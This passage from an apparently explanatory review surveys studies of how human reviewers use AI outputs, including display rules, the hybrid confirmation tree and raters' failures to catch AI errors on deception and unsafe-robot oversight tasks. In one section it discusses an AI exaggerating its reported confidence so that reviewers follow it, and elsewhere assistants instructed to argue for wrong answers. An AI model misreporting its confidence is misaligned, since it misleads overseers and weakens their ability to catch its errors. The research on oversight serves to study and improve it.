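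The researchers first gave 142 people a mix of these displays and recorded how they did. They then used a method called Q-learning to estimate which display worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the kind of question, the person's earlier results and motivation to think hard, and whether the AI was right. To maximize accuracy, the software tended to show the recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and nothing when it was wrong.

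In an experiment with 316 people, this rule produced more accurate decisions than showing the recommendation and explanation every time. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people who like to think hard reached 75% accuracy with the rule, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In a second experiment with 964 people, the rule also beat random displays and explanations alone.

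The main weakness of the experiments is that the software had information on whether the AI was right on each question, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two possible answers, knowing that the AI is wrong also reveals the right answer, so no reviewer is needed. The experiments therefore show how much people gain when wrong outputs are hidden, but a real rule would have to predict which outputs are wrong. The learned rule for defendants did not have the correct answers, and it was right about whether to advise 74% of the time.

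Showing less of the output didn't always make people more careful. In the first experiment, people who saw only an explanation relied on the AI's mistakes more than people who also saw its recommendation. But a rule designed to help people learn often showed only explanations to those less inclined to think hard. These people later did better without help than those who had used the accuracy rule. The second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in learning.

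Rules can also adapt to each person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support to give them on each type of input.

### What reviewers infer from a missing output

The main objection to selective display is that reviewers notice when an output is missing and draw conclusions from its absence. If the software hides outputs when the AI's confidence is low, a reviewer who knows the rule can infer low confidence from a blank screen. In the three-group example, hiding the output in the first group would then change little. The reviewer would lose only the AI's answer, which adds little information because it is right 55% of the time. Hiding it would help only if she would otherwise give the answer more weight than its accuracy justifies.

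A missing output can be useful information. Suppose 20% of essays are plagiarized, and software flags 10% of all essays, of which 90% are plagiarized. About 12% of the unflagged essays are then plagiarized. A teacher should be less suspicious of an unflagged essay than of an average one, but she should not treat it as cleared. If the software sometimes fails to run, a missing flag is even weaker evidence that the essay is original.

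Agarwal and colleagues calculate how much such inferences could matter. Suppose the AI automatically accepts statements with a probability above 58% and sends the rest to reviewers without its output. Data from people who had judged every kind of statement suggest that reviewers would be right on 61.2% of those. If reviewers realize that the AI has removed most of the true statements, V gives a figure of 65.3%. The researchers did not test this rule, and in the rules they did test, participants always saw a probability, even if it was only the share of true statements in the group. The experiment therefore shows what people do when told what a missing output implies, but not whether they would work it out for themselves.

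Reviewers may also trust outputs too much when they see only some of them. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people accepted 68% of the algorithm's estimates when these appeared at random, compared with 31% when they appeared every time. Random display gave people no reason to think the estimates they saw were better than the others. They may have assumed that the estimates were chosen for a reason, or people who see advice constantly may learn to ignore it. Either way, how often the estimates appeared affected how people responded to them, contrary to the V method's assumption. An organization that plans to show outputs occasionally should therefore test that schedule, because a pilot with constant display may underestimate how closely reviewers will follow the outputs.

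Telling reviewers the rule, and how often the answer is yes among the items with no output, would remove some of the guesswork. Trying to exploit their inferences is riskier. Agarwal and colleagues considered an AI that exaggerates its confidence so that reviewers follow it more often, for instance by reporting 100% whenever its real probability is 75% or higher. If reviewers believed these figures, predicted accuracy would rise to 74.7%, from 73.5% when the AI reports its real probabilities. Once reviewers learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%.

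## The case for keeping human and AI judgments separate

Every display discussed so far leaves the reviewer to decide how much weight to give the AI's output. Some researchers would instead have the reviewer judge each item without seeing anything from the AI, then use a fixed rule to combine that judgment with the AI's.

The argument for separate judgments is that they make agreement better evidence that an answer is right. In the opening example of 100 claims, the rater and the AI judge separately and agree on 62. Both are right on 56 of those, so their shared answers are right 90% of the time. If the rater sees the AI's answers first and copies them all, the two agree on all 100 claims, but their shared answers are right only 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone. Judge-first display produces an independent answer but then lets the reviewer overwrite it.

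### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple rule of this kind, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge an item separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides without AI help.

Let h be each person's accuracy and a the AI's. If all their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the tree is

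ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers items that the first person and the AI both get right. The second covers items where the AI is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and the third covers items where the first person is wrong and the second agrees with the AI. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, which add up to 82.6%. A second person is needed for the 38% of items on which the first person and the AI disagree.

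A reviewer who sees the AI's advice faces the same 38 disagreements per 100 items but has to settle them herself. Across the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people whose own answer differed from the advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, she would get 75.4% of items right: 56% where she and the AI both had the correct answer, 11.2% where she rejected wrong advice, and 8.2% where she accepted correct advice.

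| Who decides | Accuracy | Human judgments per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 100 |
| One person with AI advice | 75.4% | 100 |
| Majority vote, with a third person only to break ties | 78.4% | 242 |
| AI alone | 80% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 138 |

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people separately disagree with it. In this example, they both disagree on 17% of items. They are right on 9.8% of all items and wrong on 7.2%, so the tree is 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI. If the AI were right on more than about 84% of items, two people with 70% accuracy who both disagreed with it would be wrong more often than right, and the AI alone would be more accurate than the tree.

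### Ten sets of existing data

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to data from earlier experiments on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and criminal rearrest. The data cover more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. For each item, the researchers took every pair of people who had judged it without AI advice and worked out the decision the tree would have produced. They compared these decisions with those of people who had received the advice.

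The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. In four datasets, the difference could be due to chance. The tree gains accuracy because the two arrangements settle disagreements between the first person and the AI differently.

| When the person and the AI disagree | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
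| Advised person ends with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker gives the right answer | 71% | 47% |

Per 100 cases, the tree therefore gets about eight more answers right where the AI was right and about four fewer where the AI was wrong. It does better overall because opposing advice is more often right than wrong, even though advised people are much better at rejecting wrong advice.

The 34% uptake rate is probably a little low. The researchers could observe people changing their minds in six datasets, but in the other four they had to infer it by comparing people who had advice with people who didn't. In those four, they counted uptake as zero on any item where every unaided person already agreed with the AI, even though the AI offered no different answer to accept. The accuracy comparison doesn't depend on these rates.

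### Judging advice and judging items

Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, the reviewer is trying to detect correct advice among advice that contradicts her. Her hit rate is the share of correct advice she accepts, and her false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice she accepts. Two measures follow:

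discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means she accepts good and bad advice equally often, and a positive c means she is reluctant to accept either.

A hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so the typical reviewer is both poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take it. In the worked example, a reviewer with that d′ would do best by accepting nearly all the advice, which would bring her to 80.4%, barely above the AI. To match the tree, she would have to become less reluctant and also double her d′ to about 0.9.

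The tree requires a different skill, because its tie-breaker has to be good at judging the item but never has to judge the AI. This is an advantage when people know their subject better than they know the AI's weaknesses, which is probably usually the case. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised person would do better.

Some reviewers handle advice well enough to make the tree unnecessary. In the face-matching experiment that showed the AI's verdict only when it disagreed with the person's, people switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. A reviewer with those rates would score 81.9% in the worked example, almost as high as the tree, without needing a second person.

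In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI's predictions about chest X-rays were more accurate than those of 78% of the 227 radiologists, yet seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' average performance. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI was very confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. This supports keeping human and AI judgments separate by assigning a case to one or the other, rather than by collecting both judgments and combining them.

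### How independent the mistakes are

The tree's score of 82.6% assumes that people and AI make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes appear to be related in the ten datasets. Tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. If the mistakes were unrelated, the two figures would be about the same. Some cases, such as an ambiguous mole or a well-made deepfake, are hard for both people and AI. Using the 71% and 47% rates in the worked example instead of 70% lowers the tree's accuracy to 79.6%, which is still higher than the advised reviewer's but no longer higher than the AI's.

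The same thing happened in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared the tree with human majority votes in six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. So where the law allows the AI to decide, the tree may not improve accuracy. It is most appealing where a person has to approve every decision, because at least one person has always reached the final answer without AI help.

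Human and AI errors overlap less than the errors of different AI systems. On the AI-safety tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the human or the AI had it would have given 78–79% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the people and 65.3% for the AI, but attempts at routing did not achieve that gain. Replacing the first person in the tree with a second AI would save labour but lose some of this variety in errors.

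Mistakes are also easier to cancel out when a question has many possible wrong answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models from 2023 and 2024. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the right one, individual physicians still named it 30–38% of the time. A weighted vote between one physician and one model outperformed either alone. With thousands of possible diseases, two mistaken diagnosticians rarely name the same one, so agreement is good evidence that a diagnosis is right. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong answers always match.

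Prompting an AI to think differently from people does not reliably make its errors offset theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were positively correlated in forecasting tasks. It tested prompts that asked the AI to correct human errors, argue against the human view or use other information, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

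The rule has a weakness when the human and the AI make the same mistake. In Amin and colleagues' model, the reviewer errs by treating an AI that repeats her own evidence as independent confirmation. The tree makes this error on every item, because it accepts any agreement as final and nobody looks at the item again.

### Labour and real tie-breakers

A second person had to settle between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and about a third on average. An organization that now uses one advised reviewer would therefore pay for roughly seven extra judgments for each additional right answer. Some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra judgment itself, because Berger and colleagues compared the tree with one advised person working alone.

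The tree's advantage over advice depends on the tie-breaker's skill. In the five experiments where the same people judged items with and without advice, the researchers sorted the participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, but with one from the bottom third it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. Since tie-breakers see only a minority of items, an organization could reserve its best people for that role.

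All of these results come from simulations. The people whose answers served as tie-breaks didn't know they were breaking ties. A real tie-breaker would see mostly hard cases, know that two judges had disagreed, and perhaps work more slowly or cautiously as a result.

Breast screening in England offers a partial test with real people. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), Google's AI took the second reader's place on past mammograms from 45,602 women, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated. The panels did not judge independently, because they saw the first reader's opinion alongside the AI's output and the areas the AI had highlighted (Xi and Golden, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*,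 2026).

Accuracy did not fall. The AI arrangement caught 49.2% of cancers and the human one 48.0%, counting cancers that came to light up to 39 months later, and it correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women compared with 96.5%. Initial readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%. The researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by 36–44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, gives a figure of 32%. The tree therefore saves work where two people already decide, although it adds work where only one person does now.

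The panels also rejected most of the AI's early warnings. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had between them flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. After arbitration, only 8–9% of these cancers were still flagged. The panels overruled the AI on 93 cancers in all, while rightly overruling 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Hiding the AI's output from the panels might not have helped them catch many of the 93. Two human readers had between them flagged only about 14% of the cancers that appeared later, so an independent tie-breaker would probably have missed most of them too. The AI had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location.

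A tie-breaker who sees both answers may not treat them alike. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had already read. They agreed with the colleague 93% of the time and with the AI 80%. The AI made more false alarms, which explains part of the difference. But after controlling for whether the first reading was correct, the study still found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading, which suggests that the radiologists checked a colleague's work less critically. Keeping the tie-breaker independent therefore means hiding the first human reviewer's answer as well as the AI's.

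### Weak reviewers and wrong AI

The tree depends on people who can do the task unaided. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula predicts about 70% accuracy for the tree, because a tie-breaker who is close to guessing rejects the AI's correct answers about half the time. In 16 conditions, Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations or other information. The tree did worse in three, all from this experiment. Its largest loss, 6 points, was to people who saw the AI's verdict and were told how accurate it was. But the tree also had its largest win over plain advice in this experiment, where people mostly ignored that advice. If reviewers can barely do a task, persuading them to follow a good AI works better than asking for their independent opinion.

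A more serious problem is that on items the AI got wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. On items the AI got right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. By the break-even rule, the tree is more accurate overall than advised people if the AI is right on more than about 53% of items. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right on 77%.

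That calculation treats every error as equally serious. At 77% accuracy, advice becomes the better choice if a mistake on an item the AI gets wrong is about three times as serious as a mistake on one it gets right. This could easily be true when the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, as when raters audit the labels that a company will use to train its next system. It could also be true if the AI's errors repeatedly affect the same group of people, or if someone can learn which inputs the AI gets wrong and submit more of them. In the reanalysis, when the first person had caught an AI error, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 53% of the time.

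An organization concerned about one known type of error can adjust the AI instead of abandoning the tree. Berger and colleagues show in the companion paper that moving the AI's threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. If the AI flagged every mole as suspicious, a mole would be cleared only if both people cleared it, and if the AI flagged none, both people would have to flag it. A clinic that fears missed cancers can choose a setting closer to flagging every mole. Adjusting the threshold does not help with errors that nobody anticipated. To handle those, the organization needs reviewers who will keep their own answer when the AI contradicts it.

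## Can reviewers tell when the AI is wrong?

The five positions on what to show reviewers differ mainly over how often reviewers notice the AI's mistakes. An organization could safely show reviewers everything if they nearly always noticed these mistakes, but the case for delaying, hiding or separating the AI's output is much stronger if they rarely do.

The largest direct test is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October 2026 study by Shi, Christ and colleagues. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, most of which resembled AI oversight tasks. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each of two forms of help. The most common answer in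 each group of three counted as the human answer.

In the first form of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each. The answers appeared in random order without confidence figures, so raters couldn't see which one Sonnet ranked highest. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The researchers then sorted the items by whether each model, working alone, had answered them correctly.

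| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Human accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change on items the AI got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Human accuracy on items the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Break-even AI accuracy | 68.8% | 55.6% |

Seeing the candidate answers barely changed raters' overall accuracy, but their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right and fell by 16.1 points on items it got wrong. By the break-even rule, Sonnet would have had to be right on 68.8% of items for the gain to offset the loss, and it was right on 65.3%. The subtasks caused a similar loss on items Gemini got wrong, but a larger gain on items it got right. This put the break-even point below Gemini's accuracy, so raters who saw the subtasks were more accurate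 overall than unaided people, even though they missed many more of Gemini's mistakes.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. On the robot tasks, 11 people made all the unaided judgments, about 175 each, while 43 people made the subtask judgments, about 45 each. The unaided raters therefore had more practice, and with so few of them, they may also have been unusually good at the task by chance. Each form of help also used a different model, so we can't tell whether the method or the model made the difference.

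The advice raters saw also sometimes differed from the models' standalone answers. On two datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. On one of these, a set of 300 factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Without that set, they would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. But the set explains little of the fall in accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong, because Sonnet got only about a fifth of the set wrong.

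AI help appears to benefit reviewers who work alone more than groups of three who vote. For individual raters, with each dataset counted equally, seeing candidate answers raised accuracy by 10.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.6 when it was wrong, so the AI must be right 54% of the time for the help to break even. Subtasks raised accuracy by 17.5 points and lowered it by 10.8, which puts break-even at 38%. Part of the difference between individuals and groups comes from weighting the datasets equally, and voting probably explains some of it too. Three unaided raters tend to make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out, but three raters who have read the same AI output are more likely to make the same mistake.

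### How the help misled raters

Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. Among raters who chose a listed answer in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on a deception task and 16% on the task about users' preferred replies. Both tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, but its written rationales may have influenced them, or they may have found the same wrong answer appealing.

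In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that the tips had played a part. All three unaided raters correctly judged the message not to be deceptive. Three raters saw Sonnet's argument that the agent "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", and all three wrongly called the message deceptive. They were less confident (25–50%) than the unaided raters (50–75%).

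*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar problem. Participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely. They tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Yet seeing the two answers did no measurable harm. On 122 of the questions where the AI had low confidence, Xu and colleagues found that people were right 28.4% of the time without the answers and 38.3% with them, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. The answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance because people didn't reliably catch more of the AI's errors. But over-reliance usually means making more errors than one would without help, and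 there is no sign that these people did.

Bad suggestions may have harmed these participants less than the raters in the larger study, because unaided people got most of these questions wrong and a bad suggestion often replaced an already wrong answer. The AI could also search the web when it prepared its suggestions. The participants' lead over the AI alone was 0.6 points, which is less than one of the 122 questions and too small to count as complementarity.

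In the earlier study, subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual search questions, but lowered it by 41.7 on graduate-level science questions. These figures are very uncertain, because the science result comes from at most about 15 questions. Subtasks made no difference on deception tasks. The AI would turn a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of them about whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

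Shi and colleagues addressed this by having the AI explain how each subtask related to the overall question. But the AI answered most of the subtasks itself. On the cultural-knowledge questions, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater.

One item asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks included "Which option is better overall?", with the wrong reply already filled in as the answer. All three raters who saw the subtasks chose that reply, even though they generally took longer (57 to 347 seconds) than the unaided raters (27 to 80 seconds), who all chose correctly.

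AI help can also cause errors when the AI's final answer is correct. In a puzzle about a Danish film director, Gemini answered correctly, but the display showed raters only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact, and they named three different wrong directors.

### Using people's corrections

People working alone can correct an AI without spotting its error, like the tie-breaker in the hybrid confirmation tree. Unaided raters correctly refused 48 unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the raters accepted. The raters also correctly judged 31 reports about insider trading to be honest when Sonnet had called them deceptive.

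Routing can make use of such answers only if some signal shows when the person is more likely to be right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than if they had always used the better of the two sources. In the earlier study, routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, and on deception tasks the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

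AI errors are hard to detect partly because an AI can be consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, a rule that compared how consistently people and the AI answered missed 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. Across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by all three rules tested: this one and two based on the content of the question. On the other five datasets, all three missed the same 3–4%.

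Help makes routing less useful because it removes corrections that a router could have used. Unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items. The split figures imply that this share fell to about 7% when raters saw candidate answers. Routing also removes most of the gain from help on items the AI got right, because the routing rule already used the AI's answer on 60–70% of items in one comparison. On items the AI got wrong, routing was still 7.2 points less accurate when raters saw candidate answers than when they were unaided. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

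### Mistakes that reviewers can see

Many of these items were hard, so raters may have missed the AI's mistakes because they didn't know the answers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the right answer much easier to find. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist stating which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

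When the grade of 5 was too low, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too high, the averages were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one found when the 5 was too low, although a combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

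The suggested grade of 5 was three points off, and teachers could see why from the checklist, but their final grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade on average. The label made a smaller difference than that. Some of the remaining error may reflect how the teachers award marks rather than the suggestion, since no group graded the exercise without seeing one. But if the 5 did pull their grades towards it, most of that effect didn't depend on whether it came from an AI.

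Teachers deferred to harsh AI grades even though they rated the AI less favourably than a colleague. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent, and attribute much of the effect to its perceived ability. The evidence for this is weak because teachers rated even the harsh AI as less able than a colleague. They also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may partly have been justifying those grades.

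### Giving up "I don't know"

Reviewers who can't tell whether an AI is right could say so and leave the item for someone else. Most experiments don't allow this because they require an answer to every question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that let people decline to answer. In total, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

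In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the fourth study, where the AI's answer appeared automatically from the start, they were 35% and 1%.

The AI also led people to get questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. When they weren't paid for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. The share would not have fallen if they had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with the AI.

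Other participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This made them more accurate when they had the AI, but they still answered far too often. When the AI's output appeared automatically, they were right on 14% of questions and declined 7%, so they would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without the AI.

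The experiments provide little evidence of how often reviewers follow a good AI, because the AI they tested was nearly always wrong and the questions were unusually obscure. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that "I don't know" answers may not decline as much when the AI is usually right. But if they do become rarer, an organization that uses these answers to decide which items to send to a specialist will get fewer warnings about hard cases.

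### Feedback and prior knowledge

People often realize that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants who had received no warning reported noticing errors in an AI's advice, and on average they estimated that about a fifth of its recommendations were wrong. But those who accepted its biased advice more freely tended to find it more helpful.

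*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to tell a good assistant from a bad one. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answer after each discussion. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, this was always the right answer for some participants and always the wrong answer for others.

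In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued against that answer. The table shows how many people switched to the wrong answer.

| Assistant's earlier record | Told the right answer after each question | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed the two assistants about equally, and the 10-point difference could be due to chance. With feedback, they learned to resist the bad assistant but became more likely to follow the good one when it made a mistake. Basing trust on an AI's overall record can therefore make its rare errors harder to catch. Many reviewers would have trouble learning even that record, because they find out whether a grade or label was right months later or never.

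People's prior knowledge also helped them. The next table shows how often they switched to the assistant's answer when it disagreed with theirs, both when the assistant was right and when it was wrong.

| Form of advice and type of question | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answer people were least sure of | 76% | 82% |
| Conversation, answers people were very sure of | 81% | 48% |
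| One-line hint, answers people were very sure of | 25% | 32% |

When people were unsure of their answers, they were no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. When they were sure and could discuss their answers with the AI, they were much better at telling the two apart. Their score on the discrimination measure d′ was about 0.9, twice that of the typical advised reviewer in the research on the hybrid confirmation tree. The difference between sure and unsure people disappeared when the AI gave only an answer, so people seem to have needed its arguments to find the flaws.

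The comparison is imperfect because, in the two lower rows, the same assistant was either always right or always wrong, so people's view of the assistant may have affected the results as well as the quality of each argument. An assistant told to persuade people of a false claim may also be harder to resist than one that has made a mistake. But reviewers most need help on the items they are least sure about, and on those items these people showed no sign of telling right advice from wrong.

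### Why studies find both too much and too little reliance

Other research, including the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that people follow AI too little. In the data behind the hybrid confirmation tree, for example, people followed correct advice 34% of the time. Differences in how researchers run and score their experiments explain much of the disagreement between studies.

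One difference is whether people first record their own judgment, which they may then defend. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. Their own participants could consult the AI before committing to an answer, and neither the teachers in Greece nor the raters in the largest study had to record a first judgment.

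But people who record their own answer before seeing the AI's may still abandon it. All the participants in the experiments on consistently wrong assistants recorded an answer first, and how often they switched depended on their confidence and on the form of the advice. On the final question, 84% switched after a conversation with the AI if they were unsure of their answer, compared with 42% if they were very sure. Only 17% switched when they were very sure and the AI gave a one-line hint. People will therefore tend to look stubborn in experiments that show confident participants a bare verdict, and deferential in experiments that give uncertain participants a fluent explanation.

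The AI errors chosen for a study can make the same behaviour look like either problem. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with an AI on 100 items and switches to its answer 60% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

| | AI right on 90 of the disagreements | AI right on 10 of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 54 |

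The reviewer is equally poor at telling good advice from bad with both AIs, but most of her mistakes come from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) with the good AI and from over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) with the bad one. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can't detect under-reliance, because reviewers have no correct advice to reject.

Experiments can make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they would be at work if researchers create the errors by reversing some of an AI's correct answers at random. An AI's natural mistakes tend to fall on items that are also hard for people. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided raters were right on about 76% of the items that Sonnet got right but only 37% of those it got wrong. Many of the randomly reversed answers will be on easy items, where people are more likely to notice an error.

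Some papers, including the DeepMind fact-checking study, count every reviewer error on an item the AI got right as under-reliance. By that measure, raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers under-relied on about 16% of such items. But they were more accurate on those items than unaided raters, so they would show no under-reliance if unaided raters were the baseline.

Reviewers can trust the AI too much when it is wrong and also too little when it is right. Raters shown candidate answers scored 61.7%, while copying Sonnet's own answers would have scored 65.3%. Telling raters to trust the AI less might have helped them correct more of the 35% of items it got wrong, but it would also have risked lowering their accuracy on the other 65%.

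## Do stated accuracy, confidence scores and explanations help?

Reviewers need information that lowers their trust in an AI only when it is wrong, rather than a general warning to trust it less. An overall accuracy figure can help them decide how far to trust the system in general, but not which verdicts to reject, because it is the same for every item. Confidence scores and explanations differ from item to item, so they could help with both.

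### Stated accuracy

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people each read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American TV show on which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. The real one had to answer questions truthfully, while the other two could lie. Participants guessed who was real in each transcript. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch.

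The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of a larger set of transcripts. The researchers chose each group of five transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of them. They told about half of the participants how many it had got right.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy undisclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, undisclosed | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
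|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often, however good or bad it was. The weakest AI therefore pulled them below the accuracy of their own first guesses, and disclosure prevented the drop. The strongest AI helped either way. (The 2-point changes could be due to chance.)

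Participants typically expected the AI to be right on three transcripts out of five. The strongest AI was right that often, so disclosing its accuracy gave them no new information. None of the AIs was better than people expected, so the experiment couldn't test whether disclosure helps people who underrate an AI. The fake-review data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed suggest that disclosure can help people who would otherwise ignore a good AI.

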